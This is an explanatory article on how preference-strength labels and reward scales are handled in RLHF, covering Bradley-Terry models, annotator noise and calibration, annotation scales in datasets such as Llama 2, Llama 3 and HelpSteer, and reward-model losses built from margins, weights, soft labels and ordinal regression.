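# Preference-strength labels and the comparability of reward scales across annotators

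## Why reward values have no common unit across annotators

Developers of language models pay annotators to compare responses to the same prompt. Many annotators only pick the better response, but some also give a preference-strength label, such as "slightly better" or "significantly better", to show how much better it is. Several training methods turn these labels into numbers. The same number may not mean the same thing for different annotators, because people differ in how they use words such as "significantly" and in how much they care about what they are judging.

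Reward values lack a common unit across annotators even when annotators only choose between responses and don't label how strongly they prefer one. The problem comes from how developers use those choices.

### From comparisons to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) divides the usual procedure, known as RLHF, into three stages. First, developers take a language model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on good answers written by people. Then they ask people to compare answers, which is much easier than writing an ideal one. In one example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback, a person asked who the South African president was. One model named Jacob Zuma, and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source. The person preferred the second answer.

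The developers train a reward model on many such human choices. The model assigns each response to a prompt a number, called its reward. Developers often build it by replacing a language model's final layer with one that outputs a single score. The reward gap is the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt.

In the third stage, the developers train the language model to produce responses with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The size of the gap between two responses' rewards matters as well as its sign. In an idealised version of this stage, described by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(β × reward), where β sets how strongly training favours high rewards. With β at 1, a gap of 0.41 raises the odds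 of the better response over the worse by half, while a gap of 2.94 multiplies them by 19.

### What choices reveal about rewards

Nearly all of this rests on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model is the assumption that the probability of preferring one response is the logistic function of the reward gap:

P(first preferred to second) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

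A reward gap of zero gives a 50% probability of preferring the first response, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Conversely, if someone prefers the first response with probability p, the gap is ln(p / (1 − p)). Fitting a reward model means searching for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

Adding 5 to every reward for a prompt does not change the differences between them, because (r₁ + 5) − (r₂ + 5) = r₁ − r₂. No number of comparisons can distinguish the original rewards from the shifted ones, so a reward of 7 is neither good nor bad on its own. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a way of learning preference strength, states that comparisons determine the Bradley-Terry values of any fixed set of items only up to an additive constant. The unknown constant is harmless because training uses only the differences between rewards.

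The unit is a less obvious matter. The formula has a standard derivation, which *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) sets out for individual annotators. Each annotator attaches some value u to each response. On every occasion a random disturbance adds to each value, and the annotator picks whichever response comes out higher at that moment. If the disturbances follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, with scale τ, the probability of picking the first response is

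P(first preferred to second) = 1 / (1 + e^−((u₁ − u₂) / τ))

Here τ is the annotator's noise scale, which measures how much their judgment of the same pair varies from one occasion to another. Their choice probabilities depend only on (u₁ − u₂) / τ. The standard Bradley-Terry formula omits τ, which is equivalent to setting τ = 1 for every annotator. One unit of reward therefore equals the annotator's own noise scale, which can differ from one annotator to another.

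*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes an experiment with simulated annotators in which doubling the noise has exactly the same effect as halving every difference in value. Either change reduces how often a simulated annotator labels a given pair correctly from 90% to 75%, so it is impossible to tell from the choices alone whether the annotator is noisier or the two options are closer in value.

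### Two annotators and one pair

Suppose Ana and Ben each compare the same two responses many times, forgetting their earlier judgments before each new one. Ana prefers the first response 95% of the time, which gives a reward gap of ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94. Ben prefers it 60% of the time, which gives a gap of ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41. Ana's preference therefore appears about seven times as strong as Ben's.

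It may be. But all three rows below produce exactly the same choices.

| Ana's noise scale | Ben's noise scale | Ana's difference in value | Ben's difference in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.94 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 7.26 | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| 1 | 15 | 2.94 | 6.08 |

In the first row, Ana has the stronger preference. In the second, their preferences are equally strong, but Ben's judgments are noisier. In the third, Ben's preference is twice as strong as Ana's, but his judgments are so noisy that his choices barely reflect it. More repetitions would give more precise estimates of the 95% and the 60%, but would not show which row is correct. An annotator who always picked the first response would have an infinite reward gap, even if the preference were only a slight one for British spelling.

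Ben's labels might be noisy for many reasons. Liu and colleagues list expertise, attention, values and consistency among the ways annotators differ. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), the noise term represents commitment to the job, from full attention to random labeling. Someone clicking through a queue at the end of a shift may have strong views and still have a 60% record.

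Reward gaps are easier to compare within one person. If Ana picks her favourite in some other pair 73% of the time, her reward gap there is about 1, so she prefers the winner of the first pair about three times as strongly. Her noise scale cancels out of that ratio if it is the same for both pairs. Assuming so is an idealisation, because one person can be reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less so on others, as Liu and colleagues point out.

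One way to settle the matter is to assume that Ana and Ben attach the same values to the two responses. The whole difference between their records would then be noise, and Ben's noise scale would be 7.26 times Ana's. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) uses this assumption to estimate annotators' steadiness, up to a common factor, from one pair that they all compare. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a related model in which annotators share the same underlying scores but each has a separate trust parameter. The assumption is reasonable for the South African president example, which has a right answer that a wavering annotator probably just doesn't know. It is a poor assumption for whether a reply to a grieving user should be brisk or gentle, because it discards the differences in values that one wants to learn.

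### One reward model for everybody, or one each

Given choices from many people, developers usually fit a pooled reward model, which is a single reward model fitted to all annotators' labels without recording who gave which label. They can instead record who gave each label and fit a separate reward function to each annotator. The lack of a common unit causes problems for both approaches, but in different ways.

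Suppose Ben, in the third row of the table, instead prefers the second response 60% of the time. Ana's true values then favour the first response by 2.94 and Ben's favour the second by 6.08, so the second response should win on a straight sum. But a pooled model is fitted only to their combined choices, so it favours the first response because Ana chooses more consistently. She picks that response 95% of the time and Ben picks it 40% of the time, which averages to 67.5% and gives it a lead of 0.73.

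If the two annotators were judging a fact, it would be reasonable to weight them by consistency, since consistency is some evidence of knowledge. When they want different things, a pooled model counts consistency as strength of preference. Halpern and colleagues describe the usual approach as treating annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth.

Even if all annotators have the same noise scale, the pooled model can rank responses in a different order from their total reward. Suppose two annotators prefer the second response by 1.5 each and a third prefers the first by 4, all in the same unit. The total favours the first response by 1. But the logistic curve flattens at the top, so the third annotator's 4 counts for little more than a near-certain vote. The average probability of picking the first response is 45%, so the pooled model ranks the second one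 higher. Halpern and colleagues point out that two populations can produce identical win rates and still differ in the total of their rewards. A group with no preference also gives the same 50% win rate as a group split evenly between strong opposing preferences.

Halpern and colleagues show that with many candidate responses, unlimited comparisons and a free reward parameter for each response, the pooled model ranks responses by Borda score, the probability that a random annotator prefers the response to a random alternative. This old voting rule favours broadly acceptable responses. Many developers discard more information by keeping only the majority's choice on each pair. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on such aggregated labels favoured one response about as decisively on pairs where annotators had disagreed as on pairs where they had agreed.

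Fitting one reward function per annotator avoids averaging votes. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) does this by giving each annotator a list of weights for combining a small set of shared basic reward functions. Fitting a new annotator's weights takes only a few comparisons. The weights still include the annotator's noise scale, though, so doubling them all could mean that the annotator cares twice as much or that their judgments are half as noisy.

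The lack of a common unit does no harm as long as each reward function serves only the person it came from. If Ana's rewards were all twice as large, a developer training a model for Ana alone could halve β and get the same result. The harm comes from adding the functions up, as many proposals do. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) learns a reward function for each party from comparisons and then, in one of its variants, maximises the average value across parties. Ana's rewards favour the first response by 2.94 and Ben's favour the second by 0.41, so the first has the higher total by 2.54. If Ben's noise scale were above 7.26, the second would have the higher total. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, object to summing because doubling one person's reward function may change the best collective policy, even though it doesn't change what that person would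 choose.

### What adding up requires

Annotators' reward values lack what economists and philosophers call unit comparability, which holds when one unit of reward means the same amount for every annotator. In the formal version, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, changing each person's rewards from r to a·r + b preserves the information in them if a is the same positive number for everyone, while b can differ from person to person.

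Suppose we compare two responses by adding up their rewards across annotators. Each annotator's offset b appears in both totals and cancels. If all annotators share the same scale a, it multiplies the difference between the totals without changing its sign. But if each annotator has their own a, the scales act as weights on people, and whenever at least two people disagree about which response is better, we can make either one win by choosing the weights. Under the Bradley-Terry model, choices give each annotator their own a, equal to one over their noise scale.

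Utilitarianism, the principle of maximising total welfare, requires gains and losses to be comparable between people, as Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson explain in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (1999). In a society of two, it ranks x above y if one person gains more from the move to x than the other loses. This does not require comparing how well off each person is to begin with.

One workaround is to impose a unit. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) averages the weights that different stakeholders put on the criteria for allocating hearts, after scaling each person's list of weights to length one, so that their squares sum to one. It states that this requires fixing a common normalisation. The average depends on the normalisation chosen, which does not measure how much each person cares. Suppose one person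 cares only about the first of two criteria and another weighs them 3 to 4. If the squares of each person's weights sum to one, the average favours the first criterion 2 to 1. If the weights themselves sum to one, the average favours it 2.5 to 1.

Another option is to avoid units altogether. Alamdari and colleagues do this by using each person's ranking of the possible policies, which stays the same however that person's rewards are rescaled. But strength of preference, which a sum of rewards was supposed to capture, then counts only through rank.

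Asking people directly how much better a response is looks better than either. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better" carry information about the size of a preference that a bare choice leaves out, so a reward gap can have the right magnitude as well as the right sign. Applying this idea across people would help with Ana and Ben. If Ben wavers between the two responses but says "significantly better" when he picks one, and Ana says "slightly better" every time, then her 95% looks like a steady mild preference and his 60% like a strong one under a lot of noise. The hope is that they mean the same amount by the same words, so that their answers to "how much better?" supply the unit their choices lack.

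## What annotators are asked when they grade a preference

Whether Ana and Ben mean the same amount by "significantly better" depends partly on what the annotation form asked and how the developer told them to choose between grades. Developers differ on both, and on whether annotators judge two responses together or one at a time.

### The grades on offer

Anthropic asked crowdworkers for strength labels in its 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant, but hardly used them. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers collect and use such data, quotes the rule from Anthropic's paper. The team kept a comparison only if the crowdworker "expressed a preference stronger than the weakest available", and weighted the rest equally. The survey infers that Anthropic dropped any pair where the winner was not considerably better, but this goes too far because the rule removes only the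 weakest grade.

Meta asked its annotators to grade each preference on a four-level scale. *Llama 2* (2023) reports over a million comparisons, collected in 14 weekly batches, with grades from "significantly better" to "negligibly better or unsure". For Llama 3, Meta changed the bottom grade to "marginally better". *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that annotators graded each pair by how much more they preferred the winning response, and that Meta trained Llama 3 only on pairs with the top two grades.

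NVIDIA has published much fuller instructions with its HelpSteer datasets. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong et al., 2024) describes how annotators scored each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. The same annotators then compared the two responses, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) contains those comparisons. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) uses the same grades for a dataset four times the size, which adds science, code and 13 languages other than English.

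| Dataset | What annotators grade | Grades, weakest or lowest first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Two responses together | Four, from "negligibly better or unsure" to "significantly better" |
| Llama 3 | Two responses together | Marginally better, slightly better, better, significantly better |
| HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference | Two responses together | Slightly better, better, much better |
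| MultiPref | Two responses together | Slightly better, clearly better |
| HelpSteer2 | Each response | 0 to 4, with a written description of each score |
| PRISM | Each response | 0 to 100 |

"Slightly better" is the lowest grade in HelpSteer2-Preference but the second lowest in Llama 3, where the lowest is "marginally better". The same person could therefore mark the same pair "slightly better" on NVIDIA's form and "marginally better" on Meta's without changing their mind.

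NVIDIA records the HelpSteer2-Preference grades as numbers from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero because NVIDIA wanted to stop annotators from giving neutral grades. A seventh option covers pairs in which both responses are too bad to compare.

Annotators were to choose "much better" when only one response was correct or only one followed the instructions. "Better" included cases where one response was clearly better but the other was still appropriate. "Slightly better" was for differences that were minor or "a matter of personal preference", and never for a difference in correctness. Annotators who saw no difference were to pick the shorter response.

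These rules settle the obvious cases, but the boundaries between labels are much less clear. NVIDIA's sample pair for "slightly better" has two correct explanations of photosynthesis, and the winner has better formatting and some additional facts. Its sample for "better" has two short paragraphs on renewable energy, and the winner again has additional information. A careful annotator could easily swap those two labels. The samples don't establish an annotator's threshold, which is the size of felt difference at which they move from one strength label to the next.

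For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA had annotators score each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5 and use the difference between their two scores as a guide to the preference label. A difference of 0 to 1 meant "slightly better", 1 to 2 meant "better", and 2 or more meant "much better", so a difference of exactly 1 or exactly 2 fits two labels. An annotator's scoring habits also affect the labels. Someone who only ever gives 3s and 4s cannot produce a difference above 1, so under this rule they never choose "much better", even when one response is far better than the other.

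### How much, how sure, or how many would agree

Suppose an annotator, Ana, compares two responses that are identical except for one typo. She is certain that the clean one is better and expects nearly everyone to agree, but the difference barely matters to her. She should pick the lowest grade if asked how much better it is, but the highest if asked how sure she is or what share of people would agree with her. If she instead compares a brisk and a gentle reply to a grieving user, she might care a great deal which is better and still expect half of all people to disagree.

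Adding up rewards requires a common unit, and only the first kind of answer, about how much the annotator cares, could supply one. For Llama 3, Meta asked annotators how much more they preferred one response, which invites that kind of answer.

The lowest grade on Llama 2's preference scale, "negligibly better or unsure", covers both small differences in quality and uncertainty about which response is better. Annotators who find two poems equally good would choose it, but so would those who don't know whether Jacob Zuma or Cyril Ramaphosa is president of South Africa, even if getting the right name matters a lot to them. Over the 14 batches, the share of these labels rose dramatically and the share of "significantly better" fell. *Llama 2* attributes this to improving models, which made it harder to choose between two good responses. That is plausible, but we can't determine from the labels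 how much of the rise came from smaller differences and how much from annotators who could no longer tell which response was right.

If annotators report how confident they are, their labels add little to what their choices already show. Confidence, like choice, probably depends on the difference in value relative to the annotator's noise scale, so high confidence could reflect either a strong preference or low noise. People may also find it hard to judge their own preferences, which *ResponseRank* mentions as a drawback of asking for strength directly, along with the extra work.

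HelpSteer2's annotators marked whether they were very confident, somewhat confident or unsure in their score for correctness. The comparison form had no such question, and Wang, Bukharin and colleagues treated the strength labels as a sign of confidence. When a pair's labels averaged near zero, they discarded the pair as a "low-confidence" preference. But three annotators who answered −1, −1 and 1 may each have been quite sure of a mild preference.

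NVIDIA's strength labels mostly measure how far apart two responses are on a shared standard of quality. A right answer is "much better" than a wrong one whether or not the annotator cares about the subject. Read literally, the guidance also puts even intense personal preferences at the bottom of the scale. If both replies to the grieving user are correct and follow the instructions, and the choice between brisk and gentle is a matter of taste, Ana should mark "slightly better", just like someone with a faint preference. This probably makes the labels more alike across annotators, because they are supposed to leave out how strongly they feel.

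*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposes asking annotators about other people's preferences instead of their own. It suggests defining "slightly better" to mean that 75% of the population would think the response is better. This gives the label the same meaning for different annotators, whatever their own feelings. The proposal assumes that when labels are converted to numbers (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), their average across annotators equals the true share of people who prefer the first response.

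Francis Galton's 1907 account of a contest to guess an ox's weight is cited in support of averaging annotators' guesses about what other people like. The 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. But the guessers could look at the ox, while annotators cannot look at the population. If annotators all misjudge what other people like in the same direction, averaging doesn't remove the error.

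The assumption also fails if annotators ignore the definition and answer the ordinary question of how much better one response is. Suppose everybody finds the first response mildly better. The true share of people who prefer it is 100%, but every annotator says "slightly better" and the average is 75%. Even when annotators follow the definition perfectly, their labels estimate how many people prefer a response, not how strongly they prefer it. Ordinary choices from enough people already estimate the same share.

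### Comparing two responses and rating one

A rating is a score for a single response. Ratings bring in more of a person's scale use, which is how they turn a judgment into a label or number. It has two parts, an offset (where their answers centre) and a stretch (how widely their answers spread). Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, a method for correcting ratings annotator by annotator, writes both into a simple formula for the 0-100 scores in PRISM:

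score = stretch × reward + offset + noise

Here the reward comes from a reward model shared by all annotators, and each annotator has their own stretch and offset.

Suppose Ana scores two responses 80 and 60, and Ben scores them 50 and 30. Ben's scores are 30 points lower, but both annotators score the first response 20 points above the second, so subtracting one score from the other removes the offset. If Ben had scored them 50 and 45 instead, his difference would be only 5 points, and subtraction would not explain why it is smaller than Ana's. He might use a narrower part of the scale, or he might have a weaker preference.

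An annotator comparing two responses judges the difference in quality directly, instead of rating each response separately. The comparison has a natural zero, the point at which the two responses are equally good, and that point means the same for everyone. A rating of 70 out of 100 has no such shared meaning. But comparisons still depend on each annotator's thresholds, just as ratings depend on how widely each annotator spreads scores across the scale. If Ben needs a bigger difference than Ana before he says "much better", his labels are compressed relative to hers, as his ratings would be.

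The zero point of the scale may also be biased towards whichever response annotators read last. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that this could be a recency effect, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. NVIDIA's scale also has no zero option, so an annotator with no preference has to answer −1 or 1, and those labels can mean either a tie or a slight preference.

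Ratings miss small preferences in a different way, because a five-point scale has too few steps to record them. In HelpSteer2, when two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them 45.5% of the time. The scale also cannot separate two responses that both get the top score.

Rating each response shows whether either is any good, not just which is better. One of NVIDIA's sample tasks asks for a list of ways to prevent and treat eczema. The first response is a long list of remedies that ends mid-word. The second tells the user that their soul may be tainted and recommends spiritual guidance. NVIDIA scores them 3 and 1 for helpfulness. Many annotators would probably give the second response a 0, which would widen the difference from 2 to 3. Written descriptions and worked examples like this one help annotators give similar scores, but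 they can't cover every case.

In practice the two formats overlap. HelpSteer2 annotators rated both responses to a prompt one after the other, because Wang, Dong and colleagues found that this gave better-calibrated scores. If one response is much better, its helpfulness score should be much higher. The differences in helpfulness scores correlate at 0.90 with the strength labels. However, the same people gave both the scores and the labels in one sitting, so the correlation is weak evidence that different people mean the same thing by either.

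### Who gave which label

An annotator who marks "much better" on half of their pairs may use the label freely, or may have received pairs with unusually large differences in quality. To find out which, a researcher needs a stable identifier that links each label to its annotator, and something to compare that annotator's labels with, ideally other people's labels on the same pairs.

PRISM has stable participant identifiers, so Raj could estimate an offset and a stretch for 1,394 participants, each with at least six scores. But participants held their own conversations with the models, so few scored the same response. Raj uses the shared reward model's predictions in place of shared items, so the method works only as well as the reward model does. With HelpSteer2, Raj groups the ratings by prompt instead of by annotator, and describes this as a different problem.

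Methods that compare answers only within one annotator need annotator identifiers, but they don't need different annotators to grade the same pairs. *ResponseRank*, for example, groups comparisons by annotator and uses only the order of preference strength within each group.

Three to five people judged each item in NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, but any two annotators had few items in common. About 1,000 annotators worked on HelpSteer2, and Wang, Dong and colleagues say that individual annotators rarely received the same sets of samples. Three final labels on each of 10,681 pairs works out to about 32 pairs per person. The same calculation for HelpSteer3, with more than 6,400 annotators and 40,476 pairs, gives about 19. With so little overlap, estimating how each person used the scale would mean linking annotators through chains of shared pairs, and that would require identifiers on the individual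 labels.

Merging the labels removes more information. For each pair in HelpSteer2-Preference, NVIDIA kept the three labels closest to one another, averaged them and rounded to the nearest whole number. If those three labels differed by more than 2, it dropped the pair. For example, labels of −3, −1, 2 and 3 reduce to −1, 2 and 3, which span 4 points, so the pair is dropped. Labels of 1, 1 and 3 become a 2, which none of the three annotators chose. With labels of 1, 1, 1, 3 and 3, the two labels of 3 ("much better") are discarded. A reader cannot tell from the merged label whether those two annotators were careless, use strong words easily, or cared more than the others.

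Wang, Bukharin and colleagues measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, weighted so that large disagreements count for more. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It was 0.489 for the raw labels, 0.843 after they kept the three closest labels and dropped the widest disagreements, and 0.878 after they also dropped pairs that averaged to zero. They take this as a sign of good reliability. But keeping the labels that agree necessarily raises agreement, so 0.489 is the better guide to how similarly people answered the question.

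HelpSteer3 used annotators from two vendors. Scale AI supplied those for the general, science and code prompts, and their merged labels cluster around "better". The other vendor, Translated, handled the multilingual prompts, and those labels cluster around zero. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, but they also point out that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would leave smaller differences between the responses. NVIDIA could have tested these explanations if both vendors had graded some of the same pairs.

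## How reward-model losses use strength labels

Developers fit a reward model by adjusting it until a number called the loss, averaged over all the recorded comparisons, is as small as they can make it. When annotators only choose a winner, the loss on one comparison is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, so the loss is small when the chosen response has a much higher reward than the rejected one. The formula does not include the annotator's strength label. According to Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers most often ignore the label even when they have it and keep only which response won. Those who use it have mostly changed the formula in one of four ways.

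Suppose many annotators judge the same pair, 80% prefer the first response, and everyone gives the same strength grade whichever response they prefer. The average of the ordinary loss is lowest at a reward gap of ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39, so the model fits that gap. Few datasets have that many labels on one pair, but a reward model fits similar compromises across groups of pairs that it cannot tell apart.

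### Subtracting a margin

For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin m from the reward gap:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

Afsharrad and colleagues list one set of margins that Meta tried: 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". With a margin of 3, a gap of 3 between the two responses' rewards produces the same loss as a gap of 0 would without a margin, so training keeps widening the gap well past the point where it would otherwise have slowed. If annotators rated each response separately, developers can use the difference between the ratings as the margin, so scores of 5 and 2 give a margin of 3.

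In the example, let g be the gap in favour of the first response. The 80% who chose that response contribute a loss with gap g, and the other 20% contribute a loss with gap −g:

average loss = −0.8 × log σ(g − m) − 0.2 × log σ(−g − m)

This is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when 0.8 × σ(m − g) = 0.2 × σ(m + g). Solving for g gives

g = ln[(3 + √(9 + 16e^(−2m))) / (2e^(−m))]

With no margin the reward gap is ln 4 = 1.39, as before. It rises to 2.15 with a margin of 1, 3.11 with a margin of 2 and 4.10 with a margin of 3. For large margins the gap approaches m + ln 3, so each extra point of margin adds almost a full point to it. In the idealised form of training with β at 1, a gap of 1.39 multiplies the odds of the first response over the second by 4, and a gap of 4.10 multiplies them by 60, even though the annotators' choices are the same in both cases.

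Margins also inflate the reward gaps for slim majorities. If only 55% of annotators prefer the first response, the fitted gap is 0.20 without a margin and 1.55 with a margin of 3, which is larger than the 80% pair's gap without a margin. Only an exact tie keeps a gap of zero. *Llama 2* reports that adding the margin split the distribution of Meta's reward scores in two, more so with larger margins, and this inflation may be the reason.

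Afsharrad and colleagues object that the margin isn't based on a model of how people choose labels. In the ordinary loss, σ(g) and σ(−g) are the probabilities of the two possible choices, and they add up to 1. With a margin of 1 and a gap of 0, both numbers are 27%, so they can't be the probabilities of the only two choices.

### Multiplying the loss

NVIDIA's researchers put the number outside the logarithm instead. The scaled loss that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues introduced is

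loss = −m × log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". If every annotator in the example gives the same grade, m multiplies the whole average, which moves its lowest value but not the gap at which it occurs. The fitted gap is therefore 1.39 for all three grades.

Giving "much better" comparisons a weight of 3 has the same effect as including each one three times in the training data, which is how Wang, Bukharin and colleagues describe it. The weights matter when comparisons conflict. Suppose a reward model cannot distinguish two pairs of responses and so gives both the same reward gap. Annotators prefer the first response 80% of the time in one pair, always with the label "much better", and 50% of the time in the other, always with "slightly better". Counted equally, the two pairs average 65% and the fitted gap is 0.62. With weights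 of 3 and 1, the average is 72.5% and the gap is 0.97.

Weighting by strength can also reduce the effect of a majority. If 80% of annotators mark the first response "slightly better" and 20% mark the second "much better", the weighted votes are 0.8 against 0.6, and the fitted reward gap falls from 1.39 without weights to 0.29 with them. The scaled loss thus treats a stronger preference as extra votes. Only the ratios between the weights affect the fitted rewards, so 6, 4 and 2 would give the same result as 3, 2 and 1. But there is no obvious reason why "much better" should count as three votes rather than two or ten.

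### Replacing the choice with a probability

In the ordinary loss, a choice is equivalent to a target of 100% for the chosen response. Soft labels replace that with a lower target q, which depends on the grade:

loss = −q × log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) − (1 − q) × log σ(r_rejected − r_chosen)

Afsharrad and colleagues credit this version of the loss to a 2024 paper by Gunter and colleagues, and give example targets of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, from the strongest grade to the weakest. The loss on one comparison is lowest when σ of the reward gap equals the target q, which makes the gap ln(q / (1 − q)). The four targets imply gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62.

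When all annotators pick the same response, there is no finite fitted reward gap under the margin and scaled losses, because a wider gap always lowers the loss further. Soft labels limit the gap, and the developer sets that limit by choosing q.

When 20% of annotators pick the other response with the same grade, the average soft-label target for the first response is 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), where q is the target for the response an annotator prefers. For "significantly better" this is 0.77, which gives a reward gap of 1.21. The same choices without strength labels give a gap of 1.39, so soft labels shrink this pair's gap even for the strongest grade, while margins widen it.

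| Grade | Margin | Fitted gap with the margin, 80% prefer the first | Soft target | Fitted gap with the soft target, all prefer the first | Fitted gap with the soft target, 80% prefer the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligibly better | 0 | 1.39 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 2.15 | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| Better | 2 | 3.11 | 0.85 | 1.73 | 0.90 |
| Significantly better | 3 | 4.10 | 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.21 |

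Limiting the reward gap can be useful in itself. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on the 10% of pairs with the strongest preferences in an Anthropic dataset, measuring strength by the average reward gap across ten reward models. The training loss fell rapidly to zero as the models picked up surface patterns in the data. With soft labels the loss could not reach zero, and the models performed much better.

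### Learning the thresholds

In all three of these losses, somebody has to decide what number "significantly better" stands for. Afsharrad and colleagues propose to estimate it from the data with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. It assumes that the annotator feels a difference equal to the reward gap plus random noise, and picks a label according to which thresholds that difference exceeds. If ζ is the threshold for a grade, then

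P(first response gets this grade or a stronger one) = σ(g − ζ)

A seven-point scale from −3 to 3 has three thresholds on each side of zero, and a felt difference between the two innermost thresholds gives a label of 0. In the symmetric version of the method, the thresholds for preferring the second response mirror those for preferring the first.

The labels determine both the gap and the thresholds. Suppose 60% of annotators mark the first response "better" or stronger, and 5% mark the second response "better" or stronger. Then g − ζ = ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41, and −g − ζ = ln(0.05 / 0.95) = −2.94. This gives a gap g of 1.67 and a threshold ζ of 1.27. In practice, the reward model and the thresholds are trained together on the whole dataset, with the same thresholds for every pair. Afsharrad and colleagues also tried an "all-threshold" loss, which doesn't use probabilities and instead sums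 a penalty for each threshold that the gap is on the wrong side of.

With ordinal regression, the size of a unit of reward still depends partly on a penalty that the developer sets. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a reward model puts every training example in the right interval, multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 lowers the loss, so no finite values minimize it. They prevent this by penalizing the squares of the thresholds. Without the penalty, the rewards and thresholds kept growing throughout training. With it, the rewards on the training data settled at roughly 0 to 2 for chosen responses and −2 to −4 for rejected ones.

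### How the losses compare on accuracy

Most published tests measure how often a reward model gives the better response the higher reward, which checks the sign of the reward gap but not its size. A loss could do well on these tests because strength labels focus training on clear cases, yet still produce gaps of the wrong size.

The oldest evidence on margins comes from *Llama 2*, which reports that a margin improved accuracy, mainly on pairs whose responses were easy to tell apart. The reward models were already most accurate on "significantly better" pairs and became less accurate as the responses got more similar. Meta also whitened the scores before the reinforcement-learning stage, shifting and rescaling them to a standard mean and spread. Whitening removes any overall inflation from the margins but keeps the proportions between gaps. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because, according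 to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the improvements diminished as the amount of data grew. Meta still used the strength labels to choose training pairs, but no longer used them in the loss.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared the ordinary, margin and scaled losses by training reward models based on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on the same 6,766 pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs covering ordinary chat, harder chat comparisons, safety and reasoning. The ordinary and margin losses both scored 91.5, and the scaled loss scored 92.7. The scaled loss did better than the ordinary one on the harder chat comparisons (83.5 against 80.3) and on safety (93.2 against 90.5) but worse on reasoning (96.0 against 97.9).

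Wang, Bukharin and colleagues then repeated the comparison starting from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, which scored 93.0 by itself. Only the scaled loss improved on that score, reaching 93.7, while the margin loss reached 93.0 and the ordinary loss 92.7. They conclude that developers should adequately model the magnitude of a preference. But the margin loss also models magnitude, and it did no better than the ordinary loss in the first comparison.

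The differences were smaller in the finished language models. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues adapted the three losses to DPO, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. On Arena Hard, where another language model grades responses to difficult prompts, the ordinary, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with confidence intervals of about 3 points either way. On AlpacaEval, which also uses a language model as judge, they scored 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0, with standard errors of about 1.7. The scaled version scored slightly higher than the ordinary one on MT Bench, with 8.74 out of 10 against 8.66.

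Afsharrad and colleagues compared ordinal regression with the three older methods on a wider range of models. They trained on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, starting from three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives each method's average RewardBench score. The score for ordinal regression is from its symmetric version.

| Training data | Starting model | Margin | Scaled | Soft labels | Ordinal regression |
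|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Llama | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 |
| HelpSteer2 | Mistral | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 |
| HelpSteer2 | Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 |
| HelpSteer3 | Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| HelpSteer3 | Mistral | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| HelpSteer3 | Zephyr | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 |

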